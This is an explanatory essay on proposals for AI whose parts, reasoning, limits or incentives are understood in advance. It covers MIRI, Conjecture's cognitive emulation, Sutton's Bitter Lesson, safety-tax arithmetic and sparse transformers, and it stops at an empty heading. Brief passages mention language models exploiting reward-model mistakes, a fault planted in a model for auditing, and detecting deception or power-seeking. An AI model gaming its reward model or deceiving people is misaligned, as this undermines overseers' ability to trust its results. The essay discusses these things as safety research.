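# Recent proposals to build AI that is understood by construction

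## What does it mean for an AI to be understood by construction?

An AI system is understood by construction when its designers know, before they run it, what its parts mean, how it reasons, what limits it obeys or what its training rewards. For example, programmers wrote the rules that old chess programs used to score positions, so anyone who could read the code could tell what the program would count as a good move. Companies instead train today's chatbots on vast amounts of text and then test them to find out what they can do and how they behave. Since 2022, several research groups have proposed that designers first decide what they need to know about a system and then build only systems about which they can know it. The groups disagree about which of the four kinds of knowledge in the definition to secure, and a design that secures one may not provide the others.

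### How engineers make a modern AI system

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words, and produces other numbers, such as a score for "cat" or a probability for each possible next word. Layers of simple units turn the input into the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights determine what the network does with any input. A large network has billions of them, and nobody chooses their values by hand.

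Training finds the values. Engineers start with random weights, run an example through the network and measure how far the output lies from the right answer. Call that error $L$. Calculus gives, for each weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and using it on networks with many layers is called deep learning. After many repetitions the error is low. The engineers chose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error, but not the method by which the finished network gets its answers.

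A language model is a neural network that engineers train on text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Knowing some physics helps a network predict how a physics solution continues, and with enough text and computing power, networks learn a good deal of physics, law and programming. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task without a right answer to copy, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a developer also connects the model to tools, so that it can run code or send messages and choose its next step based on the results, the resulting system is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes.

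The score usually depends on the result and very little on how the network reached it, so the network may end up with aims that nobody chose. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) gave evolution as the precedent. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced human brains that pursue things that only tended to accompany spreading genes, which is why people use birth control. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that has worried about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, and he feared that gradient descent would repeat the pattern.

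The makers of a language model can read every weight in it, but they can't say what most of the weights are for. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* contrasts the models that his company, Anthropic, makes with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at any precise level why it chose one word over another. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

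Networks are hard to understand partly because of how they store what they have learned. When Anthropic's researchers examined language models in 2021, they found some units that stood for one recognisable word or idea, but most responded to several unrelated ones. Researchers call this superposition. A network that stores concepts in overlapping combinations can hold more concepts than it has units, which helps it learn more, and nothing in ordinary training favours an arrangement that people can read.

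The opacity already causes practical problems. A court-martial can ask a soldier to explain a decision, but *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a machine-learning system may be unable to provide an explanation. Amodei adds that lenders cannot use an opaque model to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation.

### The plan to design a mind part by part

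The people who first worried about advanced AI mostly had something more like engineering in mind. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out the design features and "cognitive architecture" that a benevolent AI would need. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, the book covers the structure of the goal system but not the content of the goals or the architecture of the intelligence that would pursue them.

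Logic-based AI systems are readable because programmers write the knowledge and the rules of inference as statements with exact meanings, which an inspector can go through. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) summarises a common view at the time that logical methods are easier to inspect than statistical ones, and that the most powerful methods tend to be among the hardest to inspect.

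Yudkowsky did not want to go back to logic programs, though. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he complained that neither the logicians nor the neural-network researchers could explain step by step how their methods would add up to intelligence. He compared them to alchemists, who memorised things one can do with acid and never noticed that they knew no chemistry. He granted that some of the methods would eventually work without being understood, given enough resources, though he thought one of them might need a computer the size of the Moon.

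All of this assumes that intelligence has simple principles to discover. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) examined that assumption in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had suggested that human-level AI needed a few conceptual breakthroughs like those in physics. Others thought the mind was a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it. If McCarthy was right, people might one day design AI far above the human level that was transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. If he was wrong, Salamon and colleagues expected gradual progress through black boxes too complicated for proofs or control in advance. They leaned slightly towards McCarthy's view. Complex learning had evolved separately in primates, crows, parrots, elephants and cephalopods such as the octopus, which suggests it isn't very hard to evolve. And a learning program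 that would in theory match any other predictor, given unlimited data and computing power, fits in a hundred lines of code.

MIRI set out to find the theory. Its 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the design of a highly reliable agent into separate problems: how it should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about logical facts, and reason reliably about agents more capable than itself. In 2017 the institute added a more practical line of work. Soares said one aim was to develop "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which would replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. He did not expect this approach to match machine learning on efficiency or speed of development, and he admitted that the new algorithms would not be able to recognize pictures of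 cats any time soon.

Deep learning, meanwhile, could do that and much more. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, in 2016 another beat one of the world's best Go players, and by 2020 language models were writing passable prose. Researchers built all of these without a theory of intelligence. In *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, one speaker from MIRI's circle had guessed that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that somebody who cared about safety from the beginning would build something very different.

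Both sides of the argument that Salamon and colleagues described had a point, in a way. The procedure for training a network is short enough for a student to learn in an afternoon, but the network it produces is a black box. Most of the field went ahead without understanding the trained networks, since researchers needed only the procedure to build a working system and had little reason to wait.

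MIRI retreated for slightly different reasons. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought remained before somebody built general AI. That time looked short partly because trained networks were improving so fast, which Soares had already called alarming in 2018. MIRI concluded that it would not manage to design a mind in time, not that designing one was impossible. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still holds that intelligence can be understood in principle, though it concedes that people are a long way from understanding it.

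### Why the idea returned

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people stopped thinking of general AI as a distant prospect. Three months later, the London company Conjecture announced a new research direction in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), with the goal of building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do; an aligned one would reliably want what its makers want.) Conjecture thought a system with predictable limits was a far simpler target than one with the right values, and a useful step towards it. The company gave few technical details because, it said, most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* also stresses urgency, warning that AI might transform society within a decade and that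 there is no known way to make such AI safe.

Urgency was part of the reason MIRI gave up on designed AI, but it is now a reason to try again because the newer proposals are far more practical. MIRI wanted to do without gradient descent, which would have meant reinventing machine learning first. Conjecture wants to train language models for narrow, predictable tasks and use them sparingly inside a larger system assembled from components. The other recent proposals also keep trained networks somewhere in the system. Part of each system therefore remains opaque, and the designers can claim to understand only what they build around the network or how they train it.

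### Four things a designer can know in advance

One way to understand a system is to know what its parts mean. If the rows of a household budget spreadsheet are labelled rent, food and wages, a reader knows what each number stands for even if they can't follow the formulas that combine them. Neurosymbolic hybrids are meant to provide this kind of understanding. They join a trained neural network to explicit symbols, rules or programs, and the designers know what the symbols stand for because they chose the meanings.

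Labels don't guarantee that anyone can follow the calculation. A person can follow it if every step is shown, as when a child writes out long division in full and the teacher can find the line that went wrong. Conjecture's cognitive emulation aims at this sort of understanding. The system would consist of bounded parts that reason in steps small enough for a human to follow and check.

An AI can be understood in the sense that we know the limits on its behaviour, just as a haulage firm that fits speed limiters knows its lorries' top speed without knowing what the drivers will decide. The proposal that pursues this kind of understanding, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model predicts what will happen next, given a situation and an action. A specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier, which is a small trusted program, checks a proof or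 certificate that the AI's output meets the specification, however opaque the AI itself is.

A formal proof here is a chain of statements in which each one follows by fixed rules from stated assumptions or earlier statements, so a machine can check every step. Engineers have used such proofs on real products for decades. MIRI's 2013 survey lists flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers, and reports that hardware designers became particularly interested after a processor flaw cost Intel $500 million. The survey also quotes the computer scientist John Fox, who warned in 1993 that such a guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions in which the system will run. Formal methods are also expensive, and developers used them on only about a tenth of CICS, a large business software system often cited as a success for these methods.

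The last kind of understanding concerns incentives. Someone buying a house would rather hear its value from a surveyor on a flat fee than from an agent on commission. The buyer can't read either person's mind, but knows that the surveyor gains nothing by misstating the value. Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit LawZero, tries to give a neural network the same lack of incentive. The network would learn to explain and predict, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

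We can easily have one of these kinds of understanding without another. We can't learn the driver's reasons from the speed limiter, and a surveyor with no stake in the sale can still be wrong about the roof. Size is also a problem, at least for the two kinds that depend on someone reading the system. MIRI asked in 2013 whether a logical system that is easy to inspect at 200 rules would still be easy to inspect at 100,000, and it had no answer. Pairing each family with one kind of understanding is also a bit rough. A hybrid that reasons by explicit rules may offer readable steps too, and a verifier can't check a specification against a world model unless the terms in both have definite meanings.

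### How this differs from interpretability research

Other researchers, who work on interpretability, try to understand what happens inside a network after it is trained, without changing how companies build AI. Their main tool against superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that picks out combinations of units that correspond to cleaner concepts, called features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

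Researchers can also trace how features act on one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. In another test, one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would detect a tendency to deceive or to seek power. In 2025 he bet that it would exist within five to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner.

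His worry is the best argument for understanding a system before building it. An interpretability researcher has to work with whatever structure training produced, and can start on each new, larger model only once it exists. A designer who insists on understanding first avoids that backlog, but has to give up any system that doesn't fit the chosen form, however capable it might be.

Some methods fall between understanding by construction and interpretability. MIRI's 2013 survey describes early attempts to extract human-readable rules from a trained neural network so that engineers could run a formal safety analysis on the rules. If the engineers discard the network and run the rules, they have a system they understood before they switched it on. If they run the network and use the rules to describe it, they are doing interpretability and have to ask how accurately the rules describe the network.

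## What must a readable design do to keep up with systems trained on ever more computing power?

MIRI gave up on designing a mind partly because trained networks were improving faster than its theory. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers kept being overtaken in this way and kept failing to learn from it. He claimed that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research was that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Anyone who proposes an AI that people can understand has to answer his argument, because a safe design protects nobody if most people use a more capable rival.

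### Sutton's argument

Sutton points out that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to work as though they will always have the computers they have now. On a fixed computer, about the only way to improve a program is to add more of what people know about the problem, and this does work. But within a few years much more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one that relied on human knowledge.

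Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied mainly on search, trying out huge numbers of possible continuations. The defeated researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned to judge how good a position was by playing against themselves. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving however much computation they get.

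In the 1970s DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used a statistical method, the hidden Markov model, which did far more computation and won. Deep learning later moved speech recognition further in this direction, with even less human knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or visual features that researchers had designed by hand. Modern networks do much better with only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over the image.

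In the pattern Sutton sees each time, researchers build their knowledge into a program, the program improves, and they find this satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they compete for researchers' time, people become attached to their own approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

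The chess example is messier than Sutton makes it sound. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, also relied on expert chess knowledge, some of it from analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. Sutton (2001) himself noted in *Verification, The Key to AI* that Deep Blue scored positions with a function that people had tuned. Nielsen finds better support for Sutton in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi without any hand-made features. So a hybrid of knowledge and search could beat everyone in 1997, and the purer method took another 20 years to arrive. That might be long enough for someone who needs a safe system only for a limited period.

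### The version that worries safety researchers

Sutton was writing about performance. The safety version of his argument adds that if designers must understand every part of a system before they run it, the system can grow only as fast as people can understand new parts. A rival developer without that rule can expand its system as fast as its supply of chips allows. Even if the two systems start level, the rival's pulls ahead, which gives customers and governments a reason to choose it.

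Suppose a team of ten can understand all the parts of a system this year, and the number of parts doubles annually. The team would need 320 people after five years and more than 10,000 after ten. The real burden might grow faster than the number of parts, because parts interact. Sutton's 2001 essay describes early chess programs made of advice about which moves to make in which positions. The more advice the programmers added, the more the rules interfered with one another unexpectedly. He concluded that any system whose knowledge people have to check will stay "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand themselves".

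*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* applies the lesson to safety. It grants that there may be plenty to learn about how artificial minds solve problems, but predicts that the fastest path to more powerful AI will continue to reveal little about this. Without some science of artificial minds, it calls the prospects for aligning AI that is smarter than people "quite dim". It also warns that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it made AI safe. Better understanding might therefore make a readable design more capable, but rivals could use the same published research.

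### What the argument leaves standing

The safety version depends on people understanding the system one part at a time. Some proposals don't require this, and the history Sutton describes doesn't obviously count against them.

The losing methods in his examples all relied on built-in knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess openings or the shape of the throat. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, distinguishes this kind of engineering from general improvements to algorithms. People designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, without building in specific knowledge of language. It is a general mechanism for learning patterns, and it improves with more data and computing power.

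Changing the training objective, like using a transformer, seems compatible with growing computing power, since gradient descent still finds the weights and more computation should still help. The interpretability company Goodfire makes a related claim about what it calls intentional design, in which researchers study what a network is learning and steer its training accordingly. Goodfire says it has no interest in hard-wiring human preconceptions and that its approach is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson". The company is assessing its own method, but its distinction between steering training and hard-wiring preconceptions is fair.

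Checking proofs also uses computation, and a machine can check a million-step proof that no human will ever read. Sutton favoured machine checking in 2001, when he argued that an AI can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. In the same essay, he identified a weakness that matters for any design with a verifier. Programs that plan ahead check their choice of action, but they almost never check their assumptions about what each action will lead to, because programmers enter those by hand. This works in chess, where the rules settle what every move does, but not for Sutton's other example, predicting whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes her a bagel. A verifier that easily handles enormous proofs may still depend on a world model that people wrote line by line, in which case human effort limits the system.

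Sutton's 2019 essay also contains a stronger claim that is harder to reconcile with readable designs. He says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. If he is right, designers will struggle to know in advance what all the parts of a capable system mean, or to follow every step of its reasoning. They could still know what its training rewarded, or limit its outputs. So neurosymbolic hybrids and cognitive emulation look more exposed to the argument than Scientist AI or guaranteed safe AI, although it may also apply to those two, depending on how their world models are made.

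Sutton and people who want AI to be understood by construction also disagree about aims. In a note written three days before the verification essay, Sutton (2001) complained that AI had neglected its essential objective of handing responsibility for decisions and organisation to the AI system itself. A program that relied on its designers' understanding of the problem did not satisfy him, however well it worked. People who want AI to be understood by construction want designers to keep much of that responsibility. They can reject Sutton's aim, but they still have to worry about the history he describes, in which methods that exploit more computing power overtook methods built on human knowledge.

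### Whether language models follow the lesson

Richard Sutton is not sure that his essay *The Bitter Lesson* supports training ever larger language models, though many people cite it as the reason to do so. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he agrees that language models use massive computation, but he calls them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to run into the limits of that data and lose to systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens. When Patel asks why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, Sutton replies that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly.

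In May, MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported on a lecture he gave and noted that he still regards large-scale pretraining as a "dead end" for superintelligence.

So far language models have not stalled. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is somewhat closer to what Sutton recommends, so these figures give some support to both sides.

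Neither outcome removes the competition a readable design faces. If language models continue to improve, it has to match them. If Sutton is right, it will have to match a system that goes on learning after people start using it. Designers will find it even harder to say in advance what such a system knows, because its knowledge will change every day.

Sutton does leave room for readable designs in two ways in the interview. He describes the lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". He also looks forward to an age of designed intelligence, in which people understand how the intelligence works, though presumably he means that they will understand the learning method and not everything the system has learned. Patel suggests another possibility: once AI can do research, the number of researchers will grow along with computing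 power, so hand-crafted solutions might become practical. Sutton isn't persuaded. He says AlphaZero improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge, and asks why one would bring in the expertise of other agents.

### Safety methods that use computing power

Jesse Hoogland turned Sutton's argument into advice for safety researchers in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025). If general methods that use computation work best, he reasons, then solutions to AI safety should also improve with more computation. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer, and a longer, deeper debate should give people more confidence that the answer is honest. Another is Scientist AI, whose designers say that its estimates of risk converge on the correct prediction as it gets more computing power. He also includes interpretability tools, provided that they find the most important features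 first, so that more computation makes the explanation more complete.

Hoogland also requires that the procedure produce a safe result if run with unlimited resources. He would have theorists work out what that result would be, while experimenters check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

A comment under the essay shows why the condition matters. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. With more training, the predicted rating keeps rising, but the true quality eventually falls because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A larger reward model delays this decline, so it matters which part of the system gets the extra computing power.

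I would add (or rather, the arithmetic adds) a further requirement.

A safety method can improve with more computing power and still fall behind if capability improves faster. Whether a readable design keeps up depends on how much more computing power it needs than an ordinary design to match its capability, and whether that difference grows.

### The safety tax and the lag it causes

Researchers call the extra cost, delay or lost capability of a safer design its safety tax. A simple calculation turns a tax on computing power into a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a readable project and its rival have equal computing power at every date, that both supplies grow at this rate, and that capability depends on nothing else. If the readable design needs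 $k$ times as much computing power to reach the same capability, it gets there later by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 5}$$

A design that needs twice as much is about 5 months behind, and one that needs 100 times as much is about 2.9 years behind. The growth rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year, but the lag doesn't change very much within that range:

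| Safety tax | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 100x | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000x | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

A readable design's lag stays constant as long as the design needs the same multiple of the computing power an ordinary system needs to perform equally well. A design that is 5 months behind today will still be 5 months behind in ten years, and plenty of buyers would accept that in return for a system they could trust.

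The outlook is worse if a readable design gets harder to extend as it grows. Suppose the readable design and its rival are equally capable in year zero, and each has five times more computing power every year. Whenever the rival needs $G$ times its starting computing power to reach a new capability, the readable design needs $G^{1.5}$ times its own. To match the rival's capability in year $t$, the readable design therefore needs $5^{1.5t}$ times its starting computing power, which it won't have until year $1.5t$. It reaches the rival's year-two capability one year late, in year three, and the rival's year-four capability two years late, in year six.

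These lags start from the date the rival reached each capability. If the two systems were instead compared on the same day at the end of year two, the readable one would be level with the rival of eight months earlier. The gap keeps widening by either measure.

Slower funding has the same effect as a rising tax. If the readable project's computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, the project would need about three and a half years to reach the level its rival reaches in year two, even with no tax.

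### One measured tax

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured the penalty for making one kind of network readable. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many units.

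The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without hurting performance, freezing each one at its average value. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the one they got from an ordinary "dense" model that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later step copied that information to where the closing mark belonged.

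Researchers understood another circuit well enough to predict its mistakes. The circuit tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and the same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, both to train and to run, than dense models of comparable capability. Better training methods and software could narrow this gap somewhat. Much of the rest comes from the hardware, because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in sparse models break up those blocks. On one widely used Nvidia chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip put together. Even a chip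 designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to fetch each number separately. The team concludes that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

By the arithmetic above, a computing overhead of that size means a lag of 2.9 to 4.3 years. A sparse model with as much computing power as the best systems of November 2025 would have matched dense models from between the summer of 2021 and the start of 2023. This estimate assumes the overhead stays the same at large scale, which nobody has shown. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

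The team also spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested a procedure for explaining one weight at a time. It worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. The procedure may reduce the labour, but it doesn't reduce the computing power needed to run the models.

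Weight-sparse transformers are only partly understood by construction, because their designers choose the form in advance but find out what the circuits do only after training. They avoid the mistake that Sutton described, since nobody wrote any knowledge of Python into the networks and gradient descent found all the weights. They still need far more compute than dense models of similar ability, so avoiding that mistake is not enough for a readable design to keep up. Gao and colleagues now suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, or to examine a narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

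### How to judge a readable design

The first question about any of these designs is where its capability comes from. If people wrote most of the knowledge, Sutton's history applies directly. If an opaque network supplies most of the capability, the design may scale well, but the readable part may explain very little of what the system does.

If making a system understandable multiplies the resources it needs by a fixed amount, a readable design will lag behind ordinary systems by a fixed amount, but the lag will grow if that multiple rises with the system's size. A need for more human hours is more worrying than a need for more computing power, since the supply of chips grows much faster than the supply of trained researchers.

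A system's performance is only informative when compared with that of rivals from the same date. At current growth rates, last year's leading model was trained with about a fifth of the computing power of this year's, so a readable system that beats an old rival may still be well behind. The same applies to results in mathematics contests, where some hybrid systems have done well. Long projects are especially at risk of falling behind, and one British public programme changed course while the leading models kept improving.

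Finally, some designs work only if no one else builds anything more powerful. A three-year lag would be tolerable if a law or treaty prevented that, but much of the safety would then come from that restriction.

A design answers Sutton's challenge if it keeps the part that people understand as it grows, and never needs more than some fixed multiple of the resources an unreadable system would use. It postpones the challenge if it works only in narrow domains, depends on a later step that nobody has shown to be possible, or needs the race to build more powerful AI to stop. Postponing can still be worthwhile. A power-grid controller needs to work in only one domain, and a few years' delay could give researchers time to find the missing step.

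## Can capable AI be assembled from steps a person can follow?

Cognitive emulation is the most direct recent attempt to build AI out of steps a person can follow. When Conjecture announced the idea in February 2023, it described it as a slower path to general AI. It compared the slower and faster paths to Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Deep Blue had needed a lot of hand work and was far weaker. Conjecture still wanted to take the slower path because it thought the faster one was likely to end in disaster.

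### What Conjecture proposed

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Most machine learning is Magic, and so is a lot of human intuition. AI companies mostly gain new capabilities by building bigger networks, which adds more Magic. Long after OpenAI released GPT-3, people were still discovering new uses for it and new ways it could fail.

Conjecture admitted that a useful system would need some Magic. It wanted designers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where and why they used it. The programming language Rust takes a similar approach to memory. It normally prevents a whole class of memory errors, and a programmer who wants to do something riskier has to mark that code "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look.

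"Emulation" here means emulating a person's reasoning, not their brain. Other people have suggested scanning a human brain and running a copy on a computer. We might trust the copy because we trusted the person, but it would still be a black box. Conjecture wanted a system that follows the steps a person would. Either ordinary code or a neural network could carry out each step, as long as nothing unexpected happened in the background. A chess program of this kind would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

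Conjecture aimed for bounded systems before aligned ones because designers can bound an AI without first giving it the right aims. Laws, contracts and workplace rules depend on nobody being vastly more capable than everyone else, so Conjecture expected them to keep working for an AI that stays at roughly human ability and makes roughly human mistakes. Its proposed test was to replace the people in any procedure with cognitive emulations and see whether the procedure still works in much the same way. The emulations would keep the human ability to adapt to different tasks, but Conjecture hoped to leave out most human emotions and desires. Researchers could then use them to work on the harder problem of aligning AI that is smarter than people.

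The company did not claim that human-like thought is safe under all conditions. It did not expect such thought to survive, say, 100,000 years of self-improvement, and it accepted that a careless or malicious user could still do great harm. It published almost nothing about how to build a cognitive emulation.

### From the proposal to a programming language

By July 2023, Conjecture was describing cognitive emulation more as a product, one that would automate office work through workflows that users could read, correct and edit. The company ruled out autonomous agents and said it would not train one network to do a whole job. It conceded that the result would be less powerful than superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but it didn't believe anyone could safely build that out of black boxes.

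Suppose an insurer wanted to handle claims this way. An ordinary program would use a language model to find the date of the accident in the customer's letter, then check in its own code that the policy covered that date. It would then use a model to judge whether the photographs matched the description, and send doubtful cases to a person. Programmers call the ordinary code around the models a scaffold. Anyone who can read code can see what each model is told to do and how the program uses its answer.

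Conjecture's founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, gave more detail in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (December 2024). They define a cognitive program as anything you could write on a sheet of paper, hand to an intern and expect the intern to do reasonably well. They complain that developers can't test a neural network part by part, as they would other software, and that fixing one fault often causes another that nobody predicted.

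Leahy and Alfour's plan has five phases. The first is Tactics, an online platform on which a programmer can call a language model in a single line of code. The second is CTAC, a new programming language partly inspired by the one mathematicians use to direct Coq, a program for building and checking proofs. In Coq's language, the command "try" attempts a step and undoes it if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for language models, such as one that makes a system review what it has just done. They called CTAC an early proof of concept.

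The third phase is about covering more tasks while keeping track of the whole system. Leahy and Alfour use the example of Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. People can see what the system has learned by reading these programs. Each program was readable, but the library was becoming a mess as it grew from sensible entries such as "craftChest" to include "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

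The fourth phase covers harder tasks, which require improving the language model itself. Leahy and Alfour would like to start with an "empty" model that has learned patterns but no facts, then teach it one fact at a time and check what it concludes from each. They said this was too expensive for Conjecture, which was studying smaller adjustments to existing models instead. The fifth phase is cognitive emulation itself. They reported a fair amount of work on it, but left explaining what human cognition is and how to reproduce it for "another day".

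### What became of it

Conjecture was always small. It grew from 7 people to 20 in its first two years, as Leahy wrote in *2 Years* (2024). It released Tactics and an early version of CTAC, which are tools for writing programs that call language models. In December 2024 it showed programmers how to use them to make a text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. The company described Tactics as the foundation of cognitive emulation, but neither tool is a cognitive emulation in the sense of the 2023 proposal.

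Leahy seems to have left this work in March 2026 to become the American director of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The source is *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, a post on the newsletter site Substack by the pseudonymous writer gcoleman86, so the evidence is weak. It's unclear whether anyone at Conjecture still works on cognitive emulation.

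### The objections

Readers of the 2023 proposal asked what an experiment in cognitive emulation would look like, and which existing systems were both powerful and understandable. One said it read like a wish rather than a research agenda. The roadmap partly answers them because the tools exist and Voyager is a working example of a system that stores what it learns as code. But Leahy and Alfour report no test of whether a system built with their tools does any job better or more safely than a language model alone.

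A chess player objected to the chess example because most of his skill was an intuition about which moves looked good. He had trained it by playing and solving puzzles, and he couldn't explain it to anyone. AlphaZero seemed to him to play in much the same way. His intuition is Magic by Conjecture's own definition, so a faithful emulation of him would need a black box. If the designers left it out, they might get something like the early chess programs made of written advice, which Sutton described as hard to extend. Leahy and Alfour hope to write such intuitions down. They point out that mathematicians pass on most of their tricks for finding proofs by word of mouth, but have studied a few so thoroughly that anyone can look them up. This is encouraging for mathematics, but those few tricks cover far less than a whole profession's judgement.

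Others doubted that human-level systems would be safe. Conjecture had claimed that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems at human levels of ability. One reader replied that people plainly do not know how to build safe institutions out of humans, and offered the AI companies as evidence. Conjecture also made a weaker claim, that human failings are at least familiar and usually limited. But those failings would become much less familiar if someone ran the emulations a thousand times faster than a person thinks, or made a million copies. Leahy said in an interview that year that it would probably be easy to make a cognitive emulation superhuman by changing a few settings, and that the argument for its safety would then fail.

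Some critics thought Conjecture was just another company racing to build general AI. If its design worked, the company would own a powerful system that it had to keep locked up, and everyone else would have to take its word that the system was safe. Leahy had said he would use it to create enormous wealth and trade that for promises not to build AGI. Conjecture withheld the technical details, which made the criticism harder to answer because outsiders could not tell whether the safety came from the design or from the good intentions of the people who controlled the system. Conjecture ended up releasing tools for programmers but no rival to the leading models, so the worry was never tested.

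I think the hardest problem for the design is that the language models inside it are still opaque.

The insurer in the example can see that a model judged a photograph not to match the description, but can't see why. It could ask the model for reasons, but these may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. The scaffold does usefully limit what each model sees and what its answer can affect. Splitting the work more finely would leave less hidden inside each step, but it would also add many more steps, each of which could go wrong.

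### The arithmetic of long chains

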